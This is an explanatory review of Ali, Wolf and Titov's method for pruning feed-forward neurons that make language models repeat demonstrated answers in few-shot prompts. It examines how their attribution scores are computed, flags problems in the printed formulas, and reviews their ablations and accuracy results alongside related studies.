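# Pruning the neurons that make language models copy example answers: the attribution method of Ali, Wolf and Titov

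## The error: repeating an example's answer instead of applying the pattern

A language model can pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. In the prompt "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →", each number counts the vowels in the word before it, so the correct continuation is 3. A model that continues with 2 or 5 gives the wrong answer, repeating one from the examples. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, call this a copying error. They propose to reduce it by finding the neurons that contribute most to it and switching them off.

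In-context learning means performing a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Each worked example is called a demonstration, or shot, so the line above is a 2-shot prompt. For any prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and its prediction is the most likely one.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues found that replacing the labels in demonstrations with random ones reduced performance only marginally. The set of labels that appeared, the kind of text used as input, and the overall format mattered more. So a prompt may convey that the answer should be a small number without conveying which one, and in that case copying errors would be unsurprising.

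Ali and colleagues switch off neurons. A language model is a stack of similar blocks. In a transformer, the most common design, each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. Each neuron in the feed-forward layer multiplies the layer's inputs by its own list of weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. Setting all of a neuron's weights to zero makes its output the same for every prompt, which in effect removes the neuron from the model.

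Ali, Wolf and Titov choose the neurons by attribution, which measures how much each part of a model or input contributes to an output. Many attribution methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one part changes slightly. They use integrated gradients, a method that adds up these gradients as a quantity moves from a reference value to its actual value.

Lior Wolf's group at Tel Aviv University had already worked on attribution for transformers. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), Chefer, Gur and Wolf passed relevance scores backwards from a model's decision through all its layers to show which image patches or words had led to a classification. The later work uses relevance scores to choose which neurons to delete.

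Ameen Ali, the first author, did this work as part of his doctoral research at Tel Aviv, while visiting the University of Edinburgh, where Ivan Titov is based. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) posted a preprint under the same title on 2 October 2024. The expanded paper came out in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a companion volume to the European computational linguistics association's conference. It keeps the preprint's method and adds several controls, as well as tests of longer answers and of the models' general abilities.

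### What counts as a copying error

A prompt has the form `x₁ : y₁, …, xₙ : yₙ, xₙ₊₁ :`. S is the set of demonstrated answers y₁ to yₙ. A prediction is a copying error if it is wrong and belongs to S.

Both conditions concern only the output, so a model can meet them without copying. Suppose the whole prompt is "Dolphin → 2, Octopus →". A model that counted distinct vowels would answer 2, because the only vowels in Octopus are o and u, and that rule also fits Dolphin. The definition still classes this answer as a copying error. In the 2024 preprint, Ali and colleagues did not address this problem and treated any wrong answer from S as copying. In the 2026 version, they write of "potential copying behavior" and acknowledge that misreading the pattern can produce the same output.

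An older experiment came closer to isolating copying. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) noticed that models tend to repeat the label of whichever demonstration most resembles the test input, which they called the copying effect. To measure it, they put the test input itself among the demonstrations, with either the right label or the wrong one. On a set of product reviews, GPT-J repeated a wrong label 73.9 percent of the time and the larger GPT-NeoX 81.7 percent. With ordinary demonstrations, GPT-J misclassified only about 16 percent of these reviews. Since the experimenters chose the label and the model's answer followed it, a miscounted or misread input cannot account for most of those errors. The setting is narrower than Ali's, though, because it needs a demonstration that closely matches the test input, whereas Dolphin and Octopus are not similar in any way that affects their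 vowels.

Ali and colleagues hypothesize that a small number of neurons, which they call copying neurons, trigger the repetition, and that the same neurons do so across many tasks. If that is right, finding these neurons on a single artificial task and removing them should reduce copying errors on other tasks too. They chose vowel counting as the artificial task because a range of models do poorly on it and tend to answer with a number from the demonstrations. For the prompts used to find the neurons, they took words with one to eight vowels, gave the two demonstrations different counts, and excluded the correct count from both. Any wrong answer from S in these prompts could be a case of copying.

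### How common the errors are

Ali, Wolf and Titov measured what share of vowel-counting errors were copying errors in nine models. The largest, Llama 3 8B, has eight billion parameters (individual weights). The other eight, from the GPT-2, Bloom and OPT families, have roughly 0.1 to 2.7 billion.

| Shots | Llama 3 8B | Eight smaller models, lowest to highest | Random wrong guess (own calculation) |
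|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.835 | 0.227–0.987 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.378–0.775 | 0.286 |
| 3 | 0.691 | 0.580–0.812 | 0.429 |
| 4 | 0.792 | 0.680–0.906 | 0.571 |

These are shares of errors, so they don't measure how often each model errs. They also come from a single run, whereas most of the paper's accuracy figures are averages of five runs.

The last column is not in the paper. Seven of the eight possible counts are wrong, so if the demonstrations show n different wrong counts, a model that guesses at random among the wrong answers matches one of them n times out of seven. Ali and colleagues do not subtract this chance rate, which accounts for a good part of the total. At two to four shots, Llama 3 8B's share of copying errors exceeds the chance rate by 0.21 to 0.26. The share rises by 0.29 over that range, the same amount that random guessing would add, so the rise is not evidence that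 more demonstrations make the model copy more.

The true chance rate could be higher or lower than these figures. Words with seven or eight vowels are rare in English, and if the demonstrated counts and the model's guesses both cluster on the common values, they will match more often. In the extreme case where only the counts one to four occur, a random wrong guess would match a demonstrated answer two times in three with two shots and every time with three (own calculation). The rate would be lower if the model sometimes gave an answer that isn't a count from one to eight, or if the demonstrated counts sometimes repeated. Repeats may occur, since Ali, Wolf and Titov describe the rule against them only for their 2-shot prompts.

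The 1-shot row is the furthest above chance but the hardest to interpret, because a single demonstration is compatible with the rule "always answer 2". A model that follows this rule has failed to guess the intended task, but it has not ignored the evidence in the prompt. Two demonstrations with different answers are incompatible with the rule, and the share of copying errors drops from one shot to two in eight of the nine models. In OPT 350M, it rises from 0.227 to 0.775.

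Tasks with many possible answers give better evidence that the copying errors are real. Ali and colleagues also tested GPT2-Small, Bloom-560M and OPT-1.3B on three such tasks: turning a capital letter into a small one, a singular noun into its plural, and a verb into its -ing form. They report that most errors were again copying errors. Chance explains little of this, because a random wrong letter would match an example's answer in only 4 to 16 percent of cases at one to four shots (own calculation), and a random wrong plural would almost never match one. Some of the reported shares of copying errors rest on very few errors, because GPT2-Small gets 98 or 99 percent of the letters right at three and four shots. But it gets only 27 to 37 percent of the plurals right, which leaves many errors to classify.

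At the other extreme, the definition cannot separate copying errors from other errors. In two-label classification, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, a prompt normally shows both labels. S then contains every admissible answer, so any misclassified review counts as a copying error, whatever caused the mistake.

Ali, Wolf and Titov claim that copying errors occur at a similar rate on vowel counting and on other tasks, which they take as support for a general mechanism. Their figures for Llama 3 8B don't fit this well. On an object-counting task from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark ("I have a car, and a toaster. How many objects do I have?"), copying errors made up 10, 16, 19 and 24 percent of all errors at one to four shots, compared with 50 to 84 percent on vowel counting. Both tasks ask for a small number, so the type of answer doesn't explain the gap. It may be because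 a model that can nearly do a task tends to miss by one or two, while a model that can't do it at all repeats numbers from the prompt.

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test that avoids much of this trouble, because copying and following the rule lead to two specific, different answers. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words. In one, "or" means big, "um" means one and "nak" means many. The model is shown that "big one zud" is "zud-or-um" and has to produce the word for "big many wug". Following the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while reusing the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The researchers compared the probabilities of only these two answers, so a model with no preference between them would score 0.5 for each.

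Of 17 models, six gave the copied answer at least 70 percent of the combined probability, eight gave it at most 30 percent, and three fell in between. Size does not explain the split. Pythia-12B, released in 2023, put 80 percent on the copied answer, while the newer and much smaller Qwen3-1.7B put 9 percent on it. When Yang and colleagues deleted the closest example from the prompt, the odds of the correct answer against the copied one in Pythia-2.8B rose by a factor of about 27 (own calculation from their log-probabilities), while deleting unrelated lines changed almost nothing. This is direct evidence that the example causes the preference for the copied answer, which a count of wrong answers in S cannot provide.

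A model can prefer the copied answer to the other candidate and still rarely write it. Qwen2.5-0.5B put 86 percent on the copied answer but wrote it on only 7 percent of prompts when it could answer freely; it mostly stopped after one ending. The comparison still bears on how far Ali's figures generalize. Five of the six copying models belong to the Pythia family, while Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the Llama model in Ali's table, already favored the rule. The Llama model in the table made a high share of copying errors on vowel counting, but this may be due more to the difficulty of counting vowels than to a general tendency to copy.

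Ali and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that models fail this way because repeating an earlier answer is a "safer" failure than producing a new one that may be wrong. This would fit a training objective that penalizes unlikely outputs. On this account, text that has just appeared in the answer position becomes more probable there, which decides the output when the prompt gives the model little else to go on. The idea is plausible and agrees with what Min and colleagues found about the set of labels, but it does not by itself imply that a small group of neurons is responsible.

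### When the demonstrated labels override meaning

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, May 2026) shows how strongly demonstrated answers can influence a model. Liu tested six models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and no instruction training. The main task was to label a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" as dog or cat after eight demonstrations. When all eight carried the label opposite to the right answer, accuracy fell to between 0 and 12 percent, compared with 51 to 86 percent for a balanced mix of labels. Liu found the same result on three other two-label tasks, in the three models tested on them.

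The collapse also occurred when Liu labeled the demonstrations with a mixture of five nonsense words, including "foo" and "vex". Four models placed 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those five words, and less than 0.2 percent on "dog" for a description of a dog. In a version with four animals, eight demonstrations with one shared label reduced accuracy from 78–92 percent to zero in all three models tested. Liu concludes that models treat the words in the label position as the complete list of permitted answers.

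Most of these results differ from a copying error in which answer the prompt supports. The demonstrations in Ali's prompts are correct and share a pattern that leads to the right answer, whereas in Liu's prompts the experimenter has manipulated the labels. Eight demonstrations labeled "cat" support the rule "always answer cat" quite well, and after eight nonsense labels it is debatable whether "dog" is the right answer at all. Wrongly answering "cat" after eight "cat" labels would still meet Ali's definition, which applies whether or not the demonstrations were misleading.

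One of Liu's conditions is closer to vowel counting. In the four-animal task, some prompts included examples of only cat, bird and fish, and the test item was a dog. Accuracy was 1 percent in Pythia-1B, 44 percent in Llama-3.2-1B and 46 percent in Qwen3-8B. The prompts that Ali and colleagues use to find their neurons also leave the correct count out of the examples. A model that tends to give answers from the examples will do badly on such prompts even if it has no particular trouble recognizing the pattern, and neurons that score highly on them may generally restrict the output to the demonstrated answers.

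## How neurons are scored and removed

Ali and colleagues built 400 vowel-counting prompts of this kind, each with two demonstrations. They used 300 to score neurons and kept 100 as a validation set to decide where and how much to prune. Because vowel counting serves as a proxy for all the other tasks, using the method requires only a dictionary and a program that counts vowels, with no labeled data from the task of interest.

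For scoring, Ali, Wolf and Titov focus on prompts where the model makes a copying error. They don't report how many of the 300 prompts qualify. If copying errors made up the same share of errors here as in their 2-shot error counts, at most about 170 prompts would qualify for GPT2-Small and 113 for OPT-1.3B, even if those models got every prompt wrong (own calculation). Some of these errors would match an example answer only by chance.

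### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to explain a prediction by its input features, such as the pixels of an image. A plain gradient can miss a feature that matters. The paper's example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output.

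Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a reference input, the baseline, and moving in a straight line to the actual input. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance covered:

`IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα`

Here F is the model's output, x the input, x′ the baseline, and α the fraction of the path covered. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

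The baseline should carry no information. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) gives the usual example of a black image, to which the model assigns a score near zero. Computers approximate the integral by summing gradients at evenly spaced steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually give a result within 5 percent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise checking that the attributions add up to the change in output. Ali, Wolf and Titov use 20 steps and do not report making this check.

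In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) had already applied the method to neurons. They looked for the neurons that BERT, a model that fills in blanks, uses to express a fact such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin". They moved each neuron's activation (its output on a given prompt) from zero to its actual value in 20 steps, and attributed the probability of the correct answer to the neurons. Setting the activations of the neurons they found to zero lowered this probability by 29 percent on average, compared with 1.5 percent for neurons chosen by the strength of their activation. This gave some reason to expect that attribution would find neurons that influence an answer.

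### The score for one prompt

Ali and colleagues scale the neuron's weights instead of its activation, and they attribute a gap between answers instead of one answer's probability. They call this gap the prediction shift. For a prompt p with demonstrated answers yᵢ and correct answer y*, take a neuron with weights w and scale those weights by α. The gap for one demonstrated answer is

`gapᵢ(α) = P(yᵢ | αw, p) − P(y* | αw, p)`

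In words, it is the probability of that demonstrated answer minus the probability of the correct one. The neuron's score on the prompt is

`IG(w, p) = Σᵢ w · ∫₀¹ ∂|gapᵢ(α)|/∂w dα`

For each demonstrated answer, the integral adds up how the size of the gap responds as the neuron's weights grow from zero to their trained values. The 20-step approximation averages the gradients at α = 1/20, 2/20 and so on up to 1.

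The baseline is a neuron with zero weights, which is what pruning produces. By completeness, the score equals how much pruning the neuron reduces the summed size of the gaps, apart from the error from using 20 steps. Zeroing the neuron and rerunning the model would give the same quantity without gradients.

Using gradients saves work only if the weights of many neurons are scaled together. GPT2-Small has 12 blocks with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each. With 20 steps on 300 prompts, scaling one neuron at a time would take about 221 million gradient computations, while scaling a whole layer at a time would take 72,000 (own calculation). The printed formula describes scaling one neuron at a time. If whole layers were scaled instead, each neuron would receive a share of its layer's effect, which can differ from the effect of removing that neuron alone.

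The absolute value in the formula has odd consequences. Take a prompt with one demonstrated answer and two neurons (own calculation from the printed formula):

| | Copied / correct, neuron pruned | Copied / correct, neuron intact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.50 / 0.20 | 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Second neuron | 0.10 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.20 | 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 |

The second neuron is the better candidate for pruning, because removing it would turn a copying error into a correct answer. The first neuron only widens the copied answer's existing lead. But the second neuron scores zero, because the gap is the same size before and after, and the absolute value discards the change in sign. Without the absolute value, the first neuron would score 0.25 and the second 0.60.

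This example is extreme, since pruning one neuron out of thousands will rarely flip an answer. A more ordinary problem arises with two demonstrations. Suppose the model gives the copied answer a probability of 0.50, the correct answer 0.20 and the other demonstrated answer 0.10. The gaps between the correct answer and the two demonstrated ones are 0.30 and 0.10, for a total of 0.40. If pruning a neuron raised the correct answer to 0.30 and left the other two unchanged, both gaps would be 0.20 and the total would still be 0.40. The neuron would score zero even though it lowers the probability of the correct answer. Whenever the correct answer ranks between the two demonstrated ones, its probability cancels out, and the score reflects only how much the neuron raises one demonstrated answer's probability relative to the other's (own calculation).

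The 2024 preprint has a related inconsistency. Ali and colleagues first write the score using the absolute value of a single combined gap, the correct answer's probability minus the sum of the demonstrated answers' probabilities. They then set this equal to the sum of separate absolute gaps, but in general the two expressions agree only when there is one demonstration. The 2026 version keeps the sum of separate absolute gaps.

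### Combining the prompts

Next, they put each neuron's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and average them over the set of prompts D:

`R(w) = (1/|D|) · Σₖ (IG(w, pₖ) − min) / (max − min)`

The minimum and maximum are the neuron's own lowest and highest scores across the prompts, so rescaling removes differences in the size of neurons' effects. Suppose one neuron scores 0.001, 0.003 and 0.003 on three prompts, and another scores 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20. The first neuron's scores become 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67, and the second's become 0, 1 and 0.5, which average 0.50. The first neuron ranks higher although its raw scores are about a hundred times smaller (own calculation).

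The formula also discards the sign of the scores. A neuron with scores of −0.003, −0.001 and −0.001 narrows the gap on every prompt, yet its average under this formula is also 0.67 (own calculation). A neuron ranks high when most of its scores lie near its own maximum and a few lie far below it. A neuron that causes copying strongly but on only a few prompts ranks low.

Other researchers compare neurons with one another on the same prompt. For each prompt, Dai and colleagues selected the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score, then kept only those selected on most of the prompts for the same fact. *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* (2025), a study of models for document search, divides each attribution by the largest one in the network for the same example. Both procedures preserve the difference between large and tiny effects.

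Ali, Wolf and Titov may have done something similar and misstated it in the formula. The preprint's formula doesn't specify what the minimum and maximum are taken over, but in the text of both versions they describe normalizing the scores "across the samples", which agrees with the 2026 formula. They don't link to any code for the method, and any code they release may differ from what they printed.

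### Choosing what to prune

The last formula sets all of a neuron's weights to zero if R(w) is at least the threshold σ, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Ali and colleagues set σ by choosing what share of neurons to remove. They try rates from 1 to 10 percent in one-point steps, in one block at a time, and keep the combination of block and rate with the highest accuracy on the 100 validation prompts.

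Ali, Wolf and Titov prune neurons in one type of layer in each model family. In OPT, GPT-2 and Bloom, it is the first of the two feed-forward layers. In Llama, it is the gate projection, whose output controls how much of another layer's output passes through. In Mamba, a state-space model that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention, it is the layer that feeds each block.

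| Family | Layer, by its name in the code | Chosen block (counted from 0) and pruning rate |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | `fc1` | 125M: 5, 5%; 350M: 0, 5%; 1.3B: 14, 7%; 2.7B: 19, 3% |
| GPT-2 | `mlp.c_fc` | Small: 0, 5%; Medium: 6, 7% |
| Bloom | `mlp.dense_h_to_4h` | 560M: 11, 8%; 1.1B: 0, 5% |
| Llama | `mlp.gate_proj` | Not listed |
| Mamba | `mixer.in_proj` | 130M: 0, 8%; 370M: 0, 6% |

The pruning rates run from 3 to 8 percent, and in five of the ten models the search selected the first block. For GPT2-Small, 5 percent of one layer is about 154 neurons, or 0.4 percent of all the model's feed-forward neurons (own calculation). The hypothesis that a few neurons are responsible for copying requires a small intervention like this, but the search never tries a larger one, so the small number is partly a result of the procedure.

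For GPT2-Small, the search compares 120 settings (12 blocks times 10 rates) on 100 prompts. If a setting's true accuracy were 30 percent, its measured accuracy would typically be off by 4 or 5 points by chance (own calculation), so the winning block may have scored best partly by chance. The location of the pruned neurons is therefore weak evidence about where copying happens. This doesn't inflate the results on other tasks, which use separate data.

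A model can also improve its score on the validation prompts without recognizing the pattern, by avoiding the demonstrated answers. The correct count is never one of the two demonstrated counts, so guessing among the other six is right one time in six, compared with one time in eight when guessing among all eight (own calculation). A setting could therefore score best because it makes the model avoid the demonstrated answers, whether or not the model counts vowels any better.

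### Tests of the components

Given these oddities in the formulas, the ablations carry much of the weight. An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to see whether the results get worse. Ali, Wolf and Titov ran theirs on three models and two tasks, finding a word's antonym and turning a letter into a capital. In one variant, they attribute the probability of the model's top answer instead of the prediction shift. Another skips the normalization, and a third prunes random neurons at the same rate as the full method. These are the accuracies with one demonstration:

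| Model and task | Unpruned | Full method | Top probability | No normalization | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, capitals | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| GPT2-Small, capitals | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Bloom-560M, capitals | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| OPT-350M, antonyms | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT2-Small, antonyms | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
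| Bloom-560M, antonyms | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The last row is probably mislabeled. At every number of shots, its unpruned and full-method figures match the paper's main results for Bloom-1.1B and differ from those for Bloom-560M.

Across the 24 combinations of model, task and number of shots, the full method raises accuracy by an average of 8.0 points. The gain is 4.5 points without normalization, 2.6 with attribution to the top probability, and 0.2 with random neurons (own calculation). No variant beats the full method in any combination. So the normalization and the full method's attribution target both seem to help, even though the normalization formula, as printed, ignores the size of a neuron's effect. Perhaps pruning works better on neurons with a steady influence than on those with a large one, which may have other useful functions. A mismatch between the printed formula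 and the code would also explain the result, and the ablation results fit both explanations.

The evidence for using the prediction shift is weaker in GPT2-Small. On antonyms, attribution to the top probability ties with the full method at two shots (0.29) and four shots (0.25), and comes within 0.02 of it at one and three shots. The two quantities overlap by construction. When the model copies, its top answer is the copied one, so the simpler variant also measures how much a neuron supports that answer and omits only the comparison with the correct one. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, returned to attributing the top output in a later pruning method.

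Pruning random neurons usually has no effect or slightly hurts performance, which supports choosing neurons by score. The exception is GPT2-Small on capital letters with one demonstration, where random pruning raises accuracy from 0.24 to 0.34, about a third of the full method's gain. Ali, Wolf and Titov don't say how many random sets they drew, so this gain may be due to chance.

Ali, Wolf and Titov say that the random control matches the pruning rate, but not whether it got the same search over blocks and rates. If it didn't, the comparison can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of choosing the best of 120 settings. Some blocks may tolerate or even benefit from losing any few percent of their neurons, and the search would tend to find them. A stricter control would prune random neurons at all 120 settings, pick the best model on the validation prompts, and compare it with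 the one pruned by score.

### Other proxy tasks

To check whether the results depend on vowel counting, Ali, Wolf and Titov repeated the procedure with two other proxy tasks, giving antonyms and naming the language of a well-known person ("Macron → French"). They tested the pruned models on four word-form tasks, such as turning a verb into its -ing form. The table gives the gain in percentage points, averaged over one to four shots (own calculation, with the vowel-counting column taken from the main results).

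| Model | Vowel counting | Antonyms | Person to language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 10.4 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT2-Medium | 7.6 | 7.8 | 4.3 |
| Bloom-560M | 9.1 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 8.4 | 2.3 | 4.5 |

All three proxies help in all four models. Vowel counting gives the largest gain in three models and is level with antonyms in GPT2-Medium. The unpruned accuracies in the two sets of results differ by up to 3 points, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little.

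These results fit poorly with Ali and colleagues' three criteria for a good proxy task. The task should have clear, deterministic rules that require recognizing a pattern rather than remembering something. It should also make the model copy, and have few enough possible answers to detect copying reliably. But knowing that Macron speaks French requires memory, as does knowing an antonym, and many words have several acceptable antonyms drawn from a large vocabulary. Both tasks work anyway, so the first criterion can't be strictly necessary, though it may explain why vowel counting usually does better.

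Ali, Wolf and Titov did not test the second criterion, which is the most closely tied to the hypothesis. If the method works by finding copying neurons, a proxy on which the model makes mistakes without copying should be much less useful. They also don't report whether the three proxies select the same neurons, or even the same block. A large overlap would be direct evidence that the same neurons cause copying across tasks. Without that evidence, the gains could also come from each proxy selecting a different set of neurons whose removal happens to help.

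## What pruning does to accuracy and to other abilities

Ali and colleagues ran their main test on 18 short tasks, with one to four demonstrations per prompt. Seven tasks are algorithmic, such as changing a letter's case or picking the smallest number from a list. Five are linguistic, such as forming a plural or a past tense. Six require knowledge, such as a country's capital or the continent a place is in. They pruned each model using vowel counting as the proxy task, then tested that same pruned version on all 18.

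### Gains on the 18 tasks

For the eight GPT-2, Bloom and OPT models, the results allow 576 comparisons between a pruned model and its unpruned original. Pruning raised accuracy in 415 of them, made no difference in 133 and lowered it in 28, never by more than 4 points. The average gain is 4.8 points. It depends heavily on the type of task, as this table of average gains in percentage points shows (own calculations from the printed results):

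| Tasks | 1 shot | 2 shots | 3 shots | 4 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters: lowercase, uppercase, next letter | 12.8 | 14.0 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Lists: first, last, largest, smallest item | 6.1 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Linguistic | 5.8 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Knowledge | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| All 18 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 3.5 |

The three letter tasks account for more than a third of the total gain. With two demonstrations, pruning raised OPT-1.3B's accuracy from 0.24 to 0.83 on lowercasing and GPT2-Small's from 0.17 to 0.55 on giving the next letter. The total gain shrinks between one and four demonstrations, and the letter tasks account for about half of that decline. With four demonstrations, the two case-changing tasks have little room for improvement because most of the unpruned models already get them right more than 90 percent of the time. On linguistic tasks, the gain is as large with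 four demonstrations as with one.

Almost half of the comparisons on knowledge tasks (89 of 192) show no gain. GPT2-Small's accuracy at naming capitals is between 11 and 25 percent, depending on the number of demonstrations, and pruning changes none of these figures. Pruning can't add facts, so this result is expected if the other capitals aren't stored in the model.

The losses in accuracy are small. Bloom-560M fell from 0.66 to 0.63 on the continents task with four demonstrations. The largest drop was GPT2-Medium's, from 0.66 to 0.62 with one demonstration, on picking the last item of a list. Ali and colleagues don't report how much results varied across the five runs behind each average, so a change of 0.01 or 0.02 on a single task may be noise.

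Pruning raised average accuracy by 0.9 points on the continent task and 1.8 on the religion task (own calculation). Both tasks have only a handful of possible answers, so the correct one will often be among the demonstrations. If the search for a pruning setting had merely favored models that avoid the demonstrated answers, the pruned models should do worse on these tasks. The overall pattern doesn't fit that explanation, although Bloom-560M's losses on both tasks do.

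The 2026 paper shows the results for the two Mamba models only as a scatter plot, but the 2024 preprint by Ali and colleagues gives the numbers. Mamba-130M had the largest gain of any model, from 0.09 to 0.73 on uppercasing with one demonstration. It gained nothing on antonyms with any number of demonstrations.

Pruning the neurons found with one-digit answers also improved accuracy on two tasks that require answers longer than one token (a word or piece of a word). One task was to name the state that contains a national park, and the other was to give a country's currency with its code. Bloom-560M and GPT2-Small both improved on both tasks at every number of demonstrations, though no accuracy exceeded 0.20. On the parks task with four demonstrations, pruning raised Bloom-560M's accuracy from 0.07 to 0.20 and GPT2-Small's from 0.10 to 0.14.

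Ali and colleagues also increased the number of demonstrations to 64 for Bloom-560M and OPT-350M on the linguistic tasks. They report that pruning helped at every number of demonstrations, but that the improvement gradually shrank, with most of Bloom-560M's benefit between 1 and 20. They give these results only as a graph. The shrinking improvement limits the method's practical value, because someone with dozens of examples can put them in the prompt.

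### Results on Llama models

The largest models in the study are three Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ali and colleagues tested them on ICLEval, a benchmark with two categories of exact copying from the prompt and four of learning a rule from examples. These are the accuracies before and after pruning:

| Category | Llama 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, unstructured text | 0.87 → 0.91 | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.59 |
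| Copying, structured text | 0.33 → 0.38 | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.87 → 0.89 |
| Format rules | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.61 → 0.64 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Order rules | 0.54 → 0.58 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.94 → 0.94 |
| Statistics rules | 0.27 → 0.35 | 0.32 → 0.35 | 0.61 → 0.64 |
| List mapping | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.45 → 0.48 | 0.63 → 0.65 |

The average gain shrinks from 4.7 points in the oldest model to 2.3 in Llama 2 and 1.8 in Llama 3 (own calculation). All three models also get slightly better at copying text exactly on request. If the pruned neurons were part of a general mechanism for copying text, removing them should have made the copying scores worse.

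On the four word-form tasks used to compare proxy tasks, pruning raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 0.68 to 0.73 with one demonstration in the prompt and from 0.89 to 0.90 with four. Adding a second demonstration without pruning raised accuracy from 0.68 to 0.85, more than three times the gain from pruning. In the smaller Bloom-560M, either pruning or adding a second demonstration raised accuracy from 0.35 to 0.42.

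Ali and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B on SST-2, a task of classifying film review sentences as positive or negative. They used equal numbers of positive and negative demonstrations to check that their method does more than correct for a lopsided prompt. Pruning raised the score from 0.881 to 0.898 with two demonstrations and from 0.920 to 0.922 with four. Avoiding demonstrated answers could not produce the 2-shot gain, because a balanced prompt contains both possible answers. The 4-shot gain is too small to be meaningful, since sampling error alone would typically move either score by almost 0.01 on a test set of 1,000 sentences (own calculation).

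All these figures measure accuracy, which could improve without any change in copying. A more direct measure is the share of errors that are copying errors. For Llama 3 8B on object counting, pruning reduced this share at every number of shots:

| | 1 shot | 2 shots | 3 shots | 4 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 10% | 16% | 19% | 24% |
| Pruned | 4% | 10% | 12% | 15% |

The number of copying errors must have fallen along with their share of all errors, because Ali and colleagues report that accuracy on this task rose. The effect on accuracy is limited because most of the unpruned model's mistakes had nothing to do with copying. In the paper's graph, accuracy on this task is between 35 and 55 percent, so with one demonstration, copying errors made up at most 6.5 percent of the unpruned model's answers (own calculation). Pruning removed roughly 3 to 5 of these percentage points.

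Ali and colleagues report that pruning reduced both copying errors and total errors for GPT2-Small, Bloom-560M and OPT-1.3B on lowercasing, plurals and -ing forms. Most of these models' errors on those tasks were copying errors, so removing them could raise accuracy more than it could on object counting.

### Comparison with other methods

A user can also tell the model what the task is, for example with the instruction "Convert verbs from present to gerund form". Ali and colleagues compared such task descriptions with pruning on the four word-form tasks. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over one to four shots (own calculation):

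| Model | Neither | Description | Pruning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 29.0 | 33.0 | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| Bloom-560M | 43.8 | 45.3 | 53.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.5 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 85.8 |

In the two small models, pruning helps much more than a description, perhaps because these models follow instructions poorly. In Llama 3 8B, a description gives more than half the benefit of pruning, and with four demonstrations both give 0.90. Adding a description to the pruned Llama model makes almost no difference. So there is least reason to change the weights of the most capable model tested.

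Ali, Wolf and Titov also compared pruning with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data. They fine-tuned Bloom-560M, GPT2-Small and OPT-1.3B on vowel counting and picked the best of several training settings for each. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the word-form tasks stayed the same or fell by up to 3 points, while pruning raised it by 3 to 13 points. The comparison is fair in that both methods use the same task, but there is little reason to expect that training a model to count vowels would help it form plurals.

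Fine-tuning can help on new tasks when the training material is more suitable. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on exercises that define a term or label and then ask a question that the model can answer only from the definition. They tested it on classification tasks with made-up labels. Accuracy on three datasets that did not appear in the exercises was 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 points higher than after fine-tuning on the documents from which they had derived the exercises. This training took 57 million tokens, whereas the pruning method needs only 400 short prompts. The exercises also had no effect on the same model's preference for copied word endings, so they don't replace a method that targets copying.

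Ali and colleagues compared pruning with two methods that don't change the model's weights. Weighted In-Context Learning gives some demonstrations more influence than others, and Automatic Prompt Engineer generates instructions and keeps the best. They tested Llama 2 on classifying film reviews, with two labels and with five, and Llama 3 8B on object counting. They report that pruning beat both methods but, as with the 64-shot test, show the results only as graphs.

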